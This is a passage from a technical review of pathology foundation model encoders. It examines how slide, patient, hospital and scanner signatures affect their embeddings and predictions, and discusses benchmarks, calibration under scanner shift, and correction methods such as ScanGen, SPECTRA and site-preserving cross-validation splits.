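Magnification also affects how much encoders resemble one another. In *MOSAIC*, Chanda and Madiraju (2026) compared five encoders using linear CKA, which measures how similarly two encoders arrange the same images (1 means the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall size). Average agreement fell from 0.609 at 5× to 0.592 at 10× and 0.553 at 20×. They infer that encoders converge on the coarse organisation of tissue and diverge on cellular detail. Alternatively, low-power patches may differ in more obvious ways, such as how much of the patch is fat, which any encoder would capture.

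The trend isn't uniform. In a second group of encoders tested on TCGA, agreement rose slightly from 5× to 10× (0.517 to 0.532) before falling to 0.459 at 20×, and measures based on canonical correlation changed less consistently. The patches at each magnification were separate samples, so the comparison doesn't follow the same tissue across scales.

Changing the magnification can also change how encoders rank. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 encoders by how closely their features followed 52 cell types, which were located from gene activity in the same tissue. Scoring at 40× instead of 20× gave a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.71 to 0.78 with the original order, which means six to eight of the 55 pairs of encoders swapped order. Every pathology encoder still ranked above every encoder trained on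 everyday photographs.

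## PANDA-PLUS-Bench: recovering the slide from prostate biopsies

Every BreakHis slide is either entirely benign or entirely malignant, so it is hard to tell an encoder that recognises slides from one that recognises cancer. Prostate biopsies allow a cleaner test, because one biopsy can contain benign tissue next to tumour of more than one grade. In December 2025, Ebbert and Della Corte built PANDA-PLUS-Bench from nine such slides and measured how well the features of seven encoders identify the slide a patch came from. Researchers also use several of these encoders, including UNI2 and Virchow2, on breast tissue.

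### Nine slides with several grades each

The slides come from PANDA, a public collection of 10,616 prostate biopsy slides from two hospitals, Radboud in the Netherlands and Karolinska in Sweden. *PANDA-PLUS* (Hopson, Mildon and colleagues, 2025) re-annotated 546 of them in much finer detail. Trained undergraduates marked individual glands, and a pathologist with more than 30 years of experience checked the result. The new grades were consistently lower than PANDA's original ones, especially for high-grade tumours, so the reference grades in this field are uncertain.

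Pathologists grade prostate cancer by Gleason pattern. In pattern 3 the tumour still forms separate glands, in pattern 4 the glands fuse or form poorly, and in pattern 5 hardly any glands remain. The distinction between patterns 3 and 4 matters most because it can determine whether doctors monitor or treat a patient.

To be included in the benchmark, a slide needed more than 30 patches each of benign tissue, pattern 3 and pattern 4. Only nine of the 546 slides met all the criteria, and each came from a different patient. They supplied 2,770 patches: 569 benign, 762 of pattern 3, 1,381 of pattern 4 and 58 of pattern 5. The pattern 5 patches all came from one slide. Ebbert and Della Corte ran every encoder on the original patches and on seven altered versions, with changes such as added noise, rotation, shifted colours and removal of colour.

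They then classified the patches into Gleason patterns by a vote among the five nearest neighbours. The within-slide test trains on 80% of a slide's patches and tests on the other 20%. The cross-slide test trains on eight slides and tests on the ninth, repeating until every slide has been the test slide. The table shows the results for unaltered patches. Its last row gives the scores from guessing the slide, or always answering with the most common pattern in the training data, without using the patch.

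| Encoder | Slide recovery | Pattern accuracy within a slide | Pattern accuracy across slides | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 80.7% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 20.7 |
| Virchow2 | 81.0% | 71.8% | 47.2% | 24.6 |
| UNI | 84.6% | 76.7% | 51.9% | 24.8 |
| UNI2 | 85.0% | 71.5% | 47.6% | 23.9 |
| Phikon | 84.6% | 74.6% | 47.7% | 26.9 |
| Phikon-v2 | 85.0% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 25.0 |
| HistoEncoder | 90.3% | 79.6% | 59.7% | 19.9 |
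| Without the image | 11.1% | 55% | 46% | 9 |

(The December paper prints a gap of 20.2 points for Virchow2, which doesn't match its own accuracies.)

The slide can be predicted from the features of all seven encoders far more accurately than chance. The gap between within-slide and cross-slide accuracy is harder to interpret. Ebbert and Della Corte treat a large gap as a sign of strong slide-level confounding, but slide identity can't be a shortcut in the within-slide test, where every patch comes from the same slide. The within-slide classifier can, however, learn that slide's mix of patterns. On slide 391, for example, 154 of 241 patches are pattern 3, whereas pattern 4 is the most common label in every set of eight training slides. This difference alone could account for about nine points of the gap.

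Most of the remainder is probably domain shift, meaning that the same pattern looks different from one patient's slide to the next. This may hurt a nearest-neighbour classifier in particular. If a new slide is stained like one of the training slides, its patches will tend to land near that slide's patches and be given their labels, whatever the glands look like.

Four of the seven encoders scored between 47% and 48% across slides, hardly better than always answering "pattern 4". The score on the median slide was much higher, roughly 70 to 80% depending on the encoder, so very low scores on a few slides must be pulling the averages down. With nine slides, one that goes from 20% to 70% raises the average by 5.6 points, more than the whole spread among the six general-purpose encoders, so their ranking on this benchmark means little.

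### Why removing the colour did not remove the slide

Slide recovery stayed high on grey images, which suggests that colour is not the main cue, even though each slide takes up its dyes a little differently. Cross-slide accuracy fell by 0.5 to 4 points without colour.

One reason is that a grey image keeps part of the stain. The usual conversion replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its colours:

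grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

This discards the hue but keeps the brightness, so a heavily stained slide is still darker than a pale one. Macenko normalisation, another of the seven alterations, goes further. It starts from the fact that the darkness of a stained pixel, measured on a logarithmic scale, is approximately the sum of what the two dyes absorb:

−log(I ÷ I₀) = c_H v_H + c_E v_E

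I is the light that reaches the camera through the tissue, and I₀ is the light without tissue. The vectors v_H and v_E are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin in the image, and c_H and c_E are the amounts of each dye at a given pixel. The method estimates the two vectors, replaces them with those of a reference image, and rescales the dye amounts to match the reference. The slides then match in tint and overall stain depth.

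The method does not change how the dye is arranged across the patch, so overlapping nuclei in thick sections, slight scan blur and gland shapes remain. An encoder trained on millions of patches can pick up all of these. Ebbert and Della Corte attribute the remaining slide signal to texture, image compression and tissue structure, though their experiment can't show how much each contributes. Differences between scanner models can't explain the signal, because all nine slides come from Radboud. *Interpretable weakly-supervised learning through kernel density matrices* reports that Radboud scanned its PANDA slides on a single model.

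For most encoders, the gap between within-slide and cross-slide accuracy changed by less than 6 points over the eight versions, which is also evidence against colour as the main cause. Every encoder except UNI2 did worse when all the alterations were applied together, with cross-slide accuracy between 43.7% and 56.5%. Ebbert and Della Corte conclude that changing the images after pretraining can't undo what an encoder has already learned, and they recommend using varied data and stain changes during pretraining. That is plausible, but they didn't train any encoders to test it.

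### HistoEncoder: the most slide information and the best accuracy

HistoEncoder had both the highest slide recovery and the highest cross-slide accuracy, which is evidence against using slide recovery to predict how badly an encoder will do on new patients.

Pohjonen, Batouche and colleagues (2024) pretrained HistoEncoder with DINO on 48 million tiles of prostate tissue from 1,307 patients in Helsinki. They chose the tiles using an earlier cancer classifier, which had flagged 16 million of them as possible cancer. None of the pretraining images came from PANDA. When they plotted HistoEncoder's features for gland tissue from Radboud, benign glands, cancerous glands and the different Gleason grades formed clear clusters.

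So the same embedding separates the grades fairly well and also identifies the slide it came from. Both are possible because a classifier can predict the grade from some of the embedding's numbers without using those that track the slide.

HistoEncoder was trained on prostate tissue, and Ebbert and Della Corte suggest that encoders specialised in one organ may be more useful in the clinic. But HistoEncoder also received larger patches than the other six encoders, so without a run of it on small patches, we can't tell how much of its lead comes from the training. Its patches were 512 × 512 pixels, or about 249 µm of tissue on each side, while the others were 224 × 224 pixels, or about 109 µm, so each of its patches showed five times as much tissue. A wider view ought to help with Gleason patterns, which describe how glands are arranged, and a patch with more tissue should also be easier to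 match to its slide. The larger patches also had cleaner labels, since the winning pattern filled 89% of an average large patch and 83% of a small one.

Ebbert and Della Corte write that reduced encoding of confounders is "necessary but insufficient" for robust performance, but their table supports only "insufficient". Virchow2 had nearly the lowest slide recovery and still tied for the worst cross-slide accuracy. HistoEncoder performed best of the seven encoders without low slide recovery, so low recovery isn't necessary, at least for ranking first in this group. Ebbert and Della Corte also advise suspicion of any encoder with slide recovery above 70% and only moderate accuracy, but all seven encoders meet both criteria.

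HistoEncoder has the highest accuracy of the seven encoders, but at 59.7% it is still low. Ebbert and Della Corte compare this figure with the agreement between pathologists, a kappa of 0.43 to 0.67. The comparison makes the encoder look better than it should, because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance and plain accuracy doesn't.

### Biology also marks a slide

As in BreakHis, each slide comes from a different patient, so a slide probe picks up the patient's biology along with the effects of slide preparation, and there is no second slide from any patient to help separate the two. Tumours differ in gland size and spacing, in the surrounding fibrous tissue and in how many immune cells are present. An encoder that ignored these differences would be a poor tool for pathology. Zhang and colleagues had several slides per patient, and their patient probe was much less accurate, but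 it also had far more patients to choose from.

The benchmark also can't measure the mark left by different hospitals, which is probably stronger. In 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, Grisi and colleagues could identify which centre each biopsy came from almost perfectly using whole-slide embeddings.

Mishra and Lotter make the same point about biology in their TCGA study of breast, colon and two lung cancers. They expect tissue to vary more between samples than within one, and note that capturing this variation could help in choosing treatments. They took 250 slides of each cancer and 50 patches from each slide, and used Cliff's delta to compare distances within and between groups. The table shows the results for slide and cancer type, before and after Macenko normalisation.

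| Encoder | Slide | Slide, normalised | Cancer type | Cancer type, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.762 | 0.712 | 0.138 | 0.124 |
| UNI2 | 0.751 | 0.692 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| KEEP | 0.703 | 0.613 | 0.210 | 0.169 |
| PLIP | 0.700 | 0.557 | 0.152 | 0.093 |
| Virchow2 | 0.615 | 0.547 | 0.120 | 0.084 |
| CONCH | 0.596 | 0.563 | 0.135 | 0.112 |
| DINOv2 (everyday photographs) | 0.367 | 0.326 | 0.066 | 0.059 |

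A delta of 0.762 means that two patches from different slides are farther apart than two patches from the same slide about 88% of the time. Prov-GigaPath's delta for cancer type, 0.138, corresponds to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Three-quarters of the between-slide pairs also differ in cancer type, and many must differ in hospital, so the slide delta partly reflects those differences. Cancer type can't account for much of it, because its own effect is so weak.

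Normalisation reduced the slide effect for every encoder, so part of that effect comes from stain. Most of it remained, as in the prostate slides. For each of the six pathology encoders, normalisation removed a larger share of the cancer-type effect (10 to 39%) than of the slide effect (5.5 to 20.5%). This may be because the method damages useful information. Some of the cancer-type effect may also have come from stain, since TCGA's hospitals tended to contribute particular cancers.

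An encoder can still be useful for diagnosis despite a weak effect on overall distance. Mishra and Lotter point out that a few combinations of features can stay stable for one type of tumour while the embedding as a whole varies from slide to slide.

### The nearest neighbour in lymph nodes

*Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested whether this happens. The paper deals mostly with liver MRI scans, but it repeats the analysis on tissue images from MiniCAMELYON17, a public sample of CAMELYON17. CAMELYON17 is a collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, and the task is to find tumour that has spread to the node. The analysis used 25,853 patches from 80 slides, 51 patients and four hospitals, and about 11% of the patches contained tumour.

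For each patch, PANDA-PLUS-Bench identified the closest other patch in the embedding. This patch came from the same slide 90.6% of the time with Phikon, 88.8% with Phikon-v2, and 49.8% with DINOv2, which learned from everyday photographs. A random patch would come from the same slide 1.4% of the time. DINOv2 also had the weakest slide effect in TCGA, so pretraining on tissue seems to make an encoder more sensitive to the slide, as would be expected if the encoder learns to register fine differences between tissues in general.

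Some patients in this set have slides from two lymph nodes. If Phikon's features mainly reflected the patient's biology, a patch whose closest match was on another slide should often match the same patient's other node. This almost never happened. The closest patch came from the same patient 90.7% of the time, only 0.1 points more often than it came from the same slide. This is only a hint that preparation or local tissue matters more than the patient, because two nodes from one person may still differ, for instance if only one contains tumour.

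Pritha and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each encoder's embeddings to detect tumour, and tested it in several ways. All figures in the table are AUCs.

| Test | DINOv2 | Phikon | Phikon-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches split at random | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Patients kept apart | 0.849 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| New hospital | 0.877 | 0.977 | 0.957 |
| New hospital, features standardised by hospital | 0.872 | 0.929 | 0.925 |
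| New hospital, after ComBat | 0.876 | 0.933 | 0.921 |
| One slide's tumour direction, on another patient's slide | 0.608 | 0.842 | 0.791 |

DINOv2's embeddings contained the least slide information, but its score was the most inflated. A random split raised its AUC by 0.149, compared with 0.010 for Phikon, whose embeddings contain far clearer information about the slide. That information could add little to Phikon's AUC because the encoder already detected tumour well in new patients.

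The last row helps to explain why. For one slide, Pritha and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of the normal patches from that of the tumour patches:

u = average z of tumour patches − average z of normal patches

This gives a direction in the embedding from normal tissue to tumour. They then ranked the patches of a different patient's slide by how far they lay in that direction. The ranking was only a little better than chance with DINOv2, but had an AUC of 0.842 with Phikon. So tumour shifts Phikon's embedding in a partly consistent way from one patient to the next, even though each slide occupies its own region. Only 11 slides had at least 20 patches of each kind, and the interval for Phikon-v2 is wide, from 0.609 to 0.933. Still, the advantage of both pathology encoders over DINOv2 holds when the slides are resampled.

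The audit also tested two ways of removing acquisition information from the features, but for the hospital rather than the slide. The simpler method standardises every feature within each hospital, so that its average and spread are the same in all hospitals. ComBat, a method from genetics, is similar but adjusts the features more cautiously. Both need a batch of unlabelled images from the new hospital. Standardisation seemed to work, because a linear probe that had identified the hospital almost perfectly did no better afterwards than one without any features. But tumour detection in a new hospital didn't improve, and for Phikon it fell from 0.977 to 0.929.

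One possible reason is that the proportion of tumour patches varies between hospitals, from 0.5% to 14.8%, so the averages and spreads that the method equalises contain some of the tumour signal. The probe's failure also doesn't prove that the hospital differences are gone. A linear probe can barely distinguish hospitals once they all have the same average, but other differences can remain. In the liver part of the audit, Pritha and colleagues standardised the MRI features by scanner in the same way, and a random forest still identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.000.

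## The same 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners

The cleanest way to measure what the scanner adds to an embedding is to scan the same glass slides on several machines. The prostate benchmark has only one scan of each slide, so it can't be used for this, and comparing hospitals doesn't isolate the scanner because hospitals also differ in their patients and staining. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) did this test with 384 breast cancer slides and five scanners in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*.

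Earlier work had linked scanners to large errors in finding mitoses. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) used 200 breast tumours and four scanners. It scored detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged cells that are dividing). Detectors averaged 0.683 when trained on images from the test scanner and 0.325 when trained on images from one other scanner. But each scanner had its own group of tumours, so differences between the tumours could explain part of the gap.

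### Five scans of every slide

The slides came from one Stockholm hospital, one from each of 384 patients diagnosed in 2015. The team scanned each slide on a Grundium Ocus20, a Grundium Ocus40, a Philips Ultra Fast Scanner and two Hamamatsu NanoZoomer-XR machines, which gave 1,920 images. The two Hamamatsu machines are a useful control because a sound test should find little difference between them.

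The tissue, section thickness and dye are identical in all five scans of a slide, so any systematic difference between the embeddings must come from the scanner or its image-processing software. The Ocus20 scanned at 20× and the other scanners at 40×, so the team resized all the images to 0.435 microns per pixel before cutting them into tiles. A nucleus then has the same width in pixels on every scanner, although the Ocus20 images may contain less fine detail.

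Thirteen of the 14 encoders were trained on tissue images, including UNI2, Virchow2, Phikon-v2 and Prov-GigaPath. The other was a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs. CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were also trained to match tissue images to written captions. H0-mini is a small encoder trained by distillation, which means it learned to copy a larger encoder, H-Optimus-0.

For each scan, the team averaged the embeddings of all its tiles into one slide embedding h. The distance between two scans of a slide, on scanners A and B, is

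d = 1 − (h_A · h_B) ÷ (|h_A| × |h_B|)

This is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction. The team averaged it over all 384 slides for each pair of scanners.

A small distance between two scans of a slide is good only if different patients remain farther apart, so the team also tested whether each slide's nearest embedding among the 384 on another scanner came from the same slide. Guessing would be right 0.26% of the time. A high match rate was a warning in the prostate benchmark, but it is the aim here because it means that changing the scanner moves a slide's embedding less than changing the patient does. A high rate doesn't show that the encoder ignores staining, which is the same in both scans and can help to match them.

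The Mantel correlation compares the whole arrangement of patients on two scanners. The team listed the distances between all 73,536 pairs of patients on each scanner and calculated the correlation between the two lists. A value near 1 means that patients who look alike on one scanner also look alike on the other. The team also counted how many of each slide's nearest neighbours were the same on all five scanners.

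| Measure | Most stable encoders | Least stable encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between scans of one slide | ResNet-50, CONCH, CONCHv1.5 | UNI, UNI2 |
| Nearest neighbour is the same slide | CONCH, CONCHv1.5 | Phikon-v2 |
| Correlation of patient distances | H0-mini | Virchow |
| Neighbours shared by all five scanners | CONCH, CONCHv1.5, H0-mini | Virchow, Virchow2, Phikon-v2 |

Between the Ocus20 and the Philips scanner, CONCHv1.5 matched 81.8% of slides correctly (314 of 384), while Phikon-v2 matched only 25.8% (99 of 384). Every encoder matched nearly all slides correctly between the two Hamamatsu scanners, although Virchow's embeddings differed slightly between them even though they are the same scanner model.

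The low distances between ResNet-50's embeddings of the same slide on different scanners are misleading, because its embeddings of slides from different patients are also close together. It ranked near the bottom on matching slides and on the correlation of patient distances.

Larger and newer encoders weren't reliably more stable. UNI2 was not consistently more stable than UNI, and H-Optimus-1 was not clearly more stable than H-Optimus-0, while H0-mini often did better than the large encoder it was trained to copy. CONCH may be stable because its training images are varied, many of them figures from medical papers, or because it was trained with captions. The study can't separate the two explanations.

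### Receptor status and grade

The team then tested whether these shifts affect predictions. It trained classifiers on breast slides from 825 patients in TCGA and applied them to all five scans of the Stockholm slides. The classifiers predicted the tumour's grade and whether it carries the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and the growth-factor receptor HER2. Pathologists usually test for these receptors with separate stains, and the results guide treatment. Each classifier used attention, so it learned how much weight to give each tile when combining them. The team trained each classifier ten times, each time on a different random selection of the TCGA patients.

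AUC was largely similar across the scanners, except for grade, where it was lower on the Ocus20 for most encoders. The encoders also differed little from one another, apart from the two ResNet-50 networks, which did clearly worse. UNI and the H-Optimus models tended to score highest. CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and H0-mini were not among the best, so choosing an encoder by AUC would not have picked the most stable one.

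The predicted labels were less consistent. The team treated the five scanners as five people judging the same patients and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − E) ÷ (1 − E)

P is the share of scanner pairs that give a patient the same label, averaged over patients, and E is the share expected by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER.

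The meaning of a kappa of 0.4 depends on how common the condition is. Only 8.8% of the Stockholm patients with a HER2 result were positive. If a classifier labelled 8.8% of slides positive on each scanner, a kappa of 0.4 between two scanners would mean that 90% of patients got the same label on both. But a patient labelled positive on one scanner would have only a 45% chance of a positive label on the other.

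ResNet-50 had fairly high agreement on HER2 despite its poor AUC. The team attributes this partly to the fact that the classifier tends to predict the more common label. That can't fully explain it, because kappa already subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

Finally, the team plotted each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against its probability on another. If the scanner made no difference, all the points would lie on the diagonal. The points for the two Hamamatsu scanners lay close to it, but those for most other pairs deviated systematically, by amounts that varied with the encoder. Despite its stable embeddings, H0-mini deviated more than CONCHv1.5 between a Hamamatsu scanner and the Ocus20 when predicting grade 3.

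A shift of this kind is a calibration problem. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and the observed frequencies are the same for both scans because the patients are the same. If the probabilities are systematically higher on one scanner, at most one of the two sets can be well calibrated. The study doesn't compare the probabilities with observed frequencies, so it doesn't establish which scanners give better calibrated predictions.

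### How a stable AUC can hide a shift

A simplified classifier shows how this happens. Suppose it computes a score s as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z, and that a new scanner adds the same vector d to every slide's embedding:

s = w · z + b

s′ = w · (z + d) + b = s + w · d

Every patient's score moves by the same amount, w · d. The order of the patients doesn't change, so neither does the AUC, but all the probabilities move in the same direction.

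The patients and probabilities in the following example are invented. A classifier predicts whether a tumour is grade 3 or grade 1. Compared with scanner A, scanner B raises each probability by 0.10 and scanner C lowers it by 0.08.

| Patient | True grade | Scanner A | Scanner B | Scanner C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
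| 4 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

On every scanner, the grade 3 patient has the higher probability in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of a grade 3 and a grade 1 patient, so the AUC is always 0.96. But with a fixed cutoff of 0.5, the classifier finds four of the five grade 3 tumours on scanner A, all five on scanner B with one false positive, and three on scanner C. The predicted grades of patients 4, 5 and 6 depend on the scanner.

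AUC is usually reported separately for each scanner, which does not reveal the problem. Pooling the scans from B and C would lower the AUC to 0.925, because some grade 1 patients scanned on B would score higher than grade 3 patients scanned on C.

Real scanners don't add the same vector to every embedding. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) tested two small encoders on 480 regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five devices. Subtracting each scanner's average shift reduced the distance between a region's embedding and that of the same region on a reference scanner by 39% for one encoder and 21% for the other. This suggests that a substantial part of the shift is constant, although most of the distance remains after the subtraction.

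Their own method estimates the shift of one region from other regions on the same slide. For a scanner missing from the training data, it reduced the distance by 26% and 16%, compared with 15% and 10% for an average shift learned from the other scanners. They didn't test whether this improved diagnosis.

### Repairing the cutoff

Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, measured how much a badly placed cutoff lowers performance. They used 150 breast tumours, 50 from each of three scanners, with 1,721 mitoses and 2,714 cells that resemble them. They trained and chose the cutoff on two scanners, then tested on the third.

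Foundation models are slow to run on every candidate cell, so the team trained small networks to copy them. One of these, a ResNet-18, ranked cells slightly better after copying a foundation model than after learning from the pathologists' labels alone (AUC 0.879 to 0.894, against 0.872). Its F1 score on the new scanner hardly changed, because the cutoff was poorly set.

The fix was to add one constant to all of the small network's scores, chosen so that its predictions on unlabelled images from the new scanner matched the foundation model's as closely as possible. This can't change the ranking of the scores. With the constant added, the F1 of a larger student network, ConvNeXt-T, rose from 0.765 to 0.801, about the same as the 0.800 it reached with a cutoff chosen from the new scanner's labels. Five images were enough to come within 0.005 of that result. Retraining the network on the unlabelled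 images gave 0.805.

A simpler correction, which needs no foundation model, moves the cutoff so that the share of cells labelled as mitoses is the same as on the training scanners. This works if mitoses are equally common on the new scanner. When the team resampled the cells so that 20% or 60% were mitoses, its F1 was 0.061 to 0.083 lower than that of the correction that used the foundation model.

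The foundation model's own cutoff has to be good. UNI's was poor, and the constant matched to UNI raised the ResNet-18 score only from 0.716 to 0.720. The study also used cells from one collection that annotators had already marked, so it doesn't show that a single constant would correct patient-level predictions of grade or receptor status.

### ScanGen: training the classifier on matched scans

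Matched scans can also serve as training data. A 2022 paper, also titled *Mind the Gap* like the magnification study, pretrained an encoder on matched views from several scanners. The embeddings of the matched views became steadily more alike, but the gap in tumour segmentation performance between scanners remained. Every model did worst on the same scanner, although its scans were in the training data, so some of the gap may come from the quality of its images.

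Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, leave the encoder frozen and put a small trainable network, the projection, between it and the classifier. Their loss, ScanGen, has two parts. With d as the cosine distance defined above, applied to the projection's outputs, the loss is

L = (1 − α) × d(same specimen, different scanners)² + α × max(0, r − d(different specimens, same scanner))²

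The left-hand part pulls together two scans of the same specimen. The right-hand part pushes apart scans of two different specimens from the same scanner until their distance reaches r. Without the right-hand part, the projection could reduce the loss to zero by giving every slide the same embedding. A milder form of this made ResNet-50 look stable in the Stockholm test.

The team, at the company Lunit, studied lung cancer and predicted mutations in the gene EGFR, which help to determine treatment. It trained the classifier on 1,144 public slides and, alongside it, trained the projection with ScanGen on 54 specimens that it had scanned on six devices. It tested the result on 224 other specimens. It measured disagreement by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a specimen's classifier scores across scanners divided by the absolute value of their average, so lower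 is better.

| Encoder | AUC without ScanGen | AUC with ScanGen | Variation without | Variation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

Variation fell for all five encoders, by 69% for Phikon but only 8% for Prov-GigaPath. AUC rose for all five, by at most 0.034, but the paper gives no confidence intervals. The classifiers in the table average the tiles. With H-Optimus-0 and an attention-based classifier, which is closer to the kind used on the Stockholm slides, variation started lower and fell by only 11%, from 0.251 to 0.224.

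Training on matched scans from three scanners reduced variation across all six scanners by 27%, and the gain levelled off at five. Training on two similar scanner models from one manufacturer helped least. A hospital with an unusual scanner may not get the same benefit, because most of the test scanners had also supplied training scans.

The coefficient of variation is also a poor guide to changes in diagnosis. The scores are logits, which the classifier converts into probabilities, and a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Scores of 0.1 and 0.3 have the same coefficient of variation as scores of 1 and 3, but the first pair gives probabilities of 0.52 and 0.57, and the second 0.73 and 0.95. The paper doesn't report how many patients' scores crossed a cutoff.

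### Changing the encoder itself

A projection trained for EGFR can't be applied directly to another task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that adjusts the encoder instead. It adds trainable weights amounting to less than 5% of the encoder's total and needs no diagnoses.

The training images come from PLISM, a public dataset made from thin sections of one block containing 46 types of human tissue. Its makers stained the sections with 13 versions of H&E and scanned each on seven devices, which gives 91 combinations. The SPECTRA team used 50 combinations for training and held out the other 41, each with a scanner or a stain absent from this training.

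The encoder gets a tile from one combination and has to find the tile from the same place among 900 tiles from another combination. The loss is similar to the one Chhipa and colleagues used on BreakHis pairs. But all 900 tiles come from the same slide, stain and scanner, so the encoder can't use these to find the right tile and has to use the tissue.

The researchers applied the method to seven encoders and tested, on the held-out combinations, whether each could find the matching tile among 256. Across scanners, the success rate rose from 75–98% to over 99% for every encoder. Across stains, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. Matching across stains is harder partly because the matched tiles come from neighbouring sections, which don't contain exactly the same cells. The tissue locations were the same as in training, so these scores don't measure performance on new tissue.

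The robustness index, which compares how strongly disease and medical centre influence which images are an image's neighbours, also rose for all seven encoders, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2. The team used this index to decide when to stop training, so the gains look somewhat better than they otherwise would. A fairer test is the 38 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations, that were not used in training. Average AUC on these rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038.

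Calibration did not show the same improvement. Across 16 public image sets, the average gap between the classifiers' confidence and their accuracy widened for four of the seven encoders. The gap widened most clearly on the breast lesions of BRACS, where it grew by 2.3 to 13.5 percentage points for five encoders. BRACS has only 570 test images in seven classes, so these estimates are noisy, but for three encoders the change was larger than the variation between training runs.

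Accuracy also fell by an average of 5 points in 20 of 21 comparisons on one large test with 32 classes of TCGA images. The fine-tuned encoders may have lost a hospital shortcut or real information about the tissue, and the SPECTRA team can't determine which. The team also didn't compare a classifier's probabilities across several scans of the same patient's slide, so the shift found in Stockholm could persist after this training.

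Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report similar gains in robustness in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 but, as the SPECTRA paper points out, don't describe their training method. The calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) shrank for five encoders and grew for the other five.

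## Recovering the hospital and the patient from tissue slides

A hospital's site signature includes traces of its scanner and of how its laboratory fixes, cuts and stains tissue. Researchers first studied site signatures on a large scale in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which holds over 20,000 digital slides of tissue from more than 140 institutions. Many groups have trained and tested classifiers on TCGA alone.

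### The hospital behind a TCGA slide

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained a network to identify the hospital that had supplied a slide. They did this separately for each of six cancers, using slides from over 3,000 patients in total. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. Hospitals treat different patients, so the team trained another network on patients' recorded characteristics, such as age and tumour stage, instead of images. Its AUC averaged only 0.623.

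The hospital remained identifiable after the colours were standardised. The team tried Macenko normalisation, Reinhard normalisation (which matches the average and spread of the colours to a reference) and two conversions to grey. AUC fell most with grey images, but its average stayed above 0.85 for every method and cancer. In the breast slides, normalisation evened out some of the colour differences between hospitals but had little effect on differences in texture.

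To compare the effects of staining and biology, the team used breast slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. A network had to pick out 23 target slides from 69. The team could make the targets differ biologically, by choosing tumours without the oestrogen receptor, or technically, by raising the hue, saturation and brightness by up to 5%. The colour change had a larger effect than the biological difference. When every target slide had the colour change, the AUC was 1.00, and converting the images to grey lowered it only to 0.934.

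The site signature can serve as a shortcut in TCGA because the hospitals differed in the proportions of breast cancer patients positive for ER, the progesterone receptor (PR) and HER2, and in how often the disease progressed within three years. The disease progressed within that time in most patients at only two hospitals, so a network that recognised either hospital could predict a poor outcome without using any features of the tumour.

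### Splits that keep hospitals apart

A classifier can still use this shortcut when the data are split by patient, because a new patient's slides carry the same signature as training slides from the same hospital. Howard and colleagues therefore proposed a site-preserving split, which puts all of a hospital's patients in the same cross-validation fold, so that the classifier is always tested on hospitals it was not trained on.

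Assigning whole hospitals at random could leave one fold with nearly all the positive cases. The team chose the assignment that minimises

error = Σ_f Σ_c (Σ_s m_sc n_sf − N_f ÷ k)²

Here n_sf is the number of patients at hospital s with label f, N_f is the total number with that label, and k is the number of folds. Every hospital must go into exactly one fold, and m_sc is 1 if hospital s goes into fold c and 0 otherwise. The error is zero when each fold has an equal share of every label.

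Take six hospitals with these invented numbers of patients, and three folds:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Negative | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 35 |

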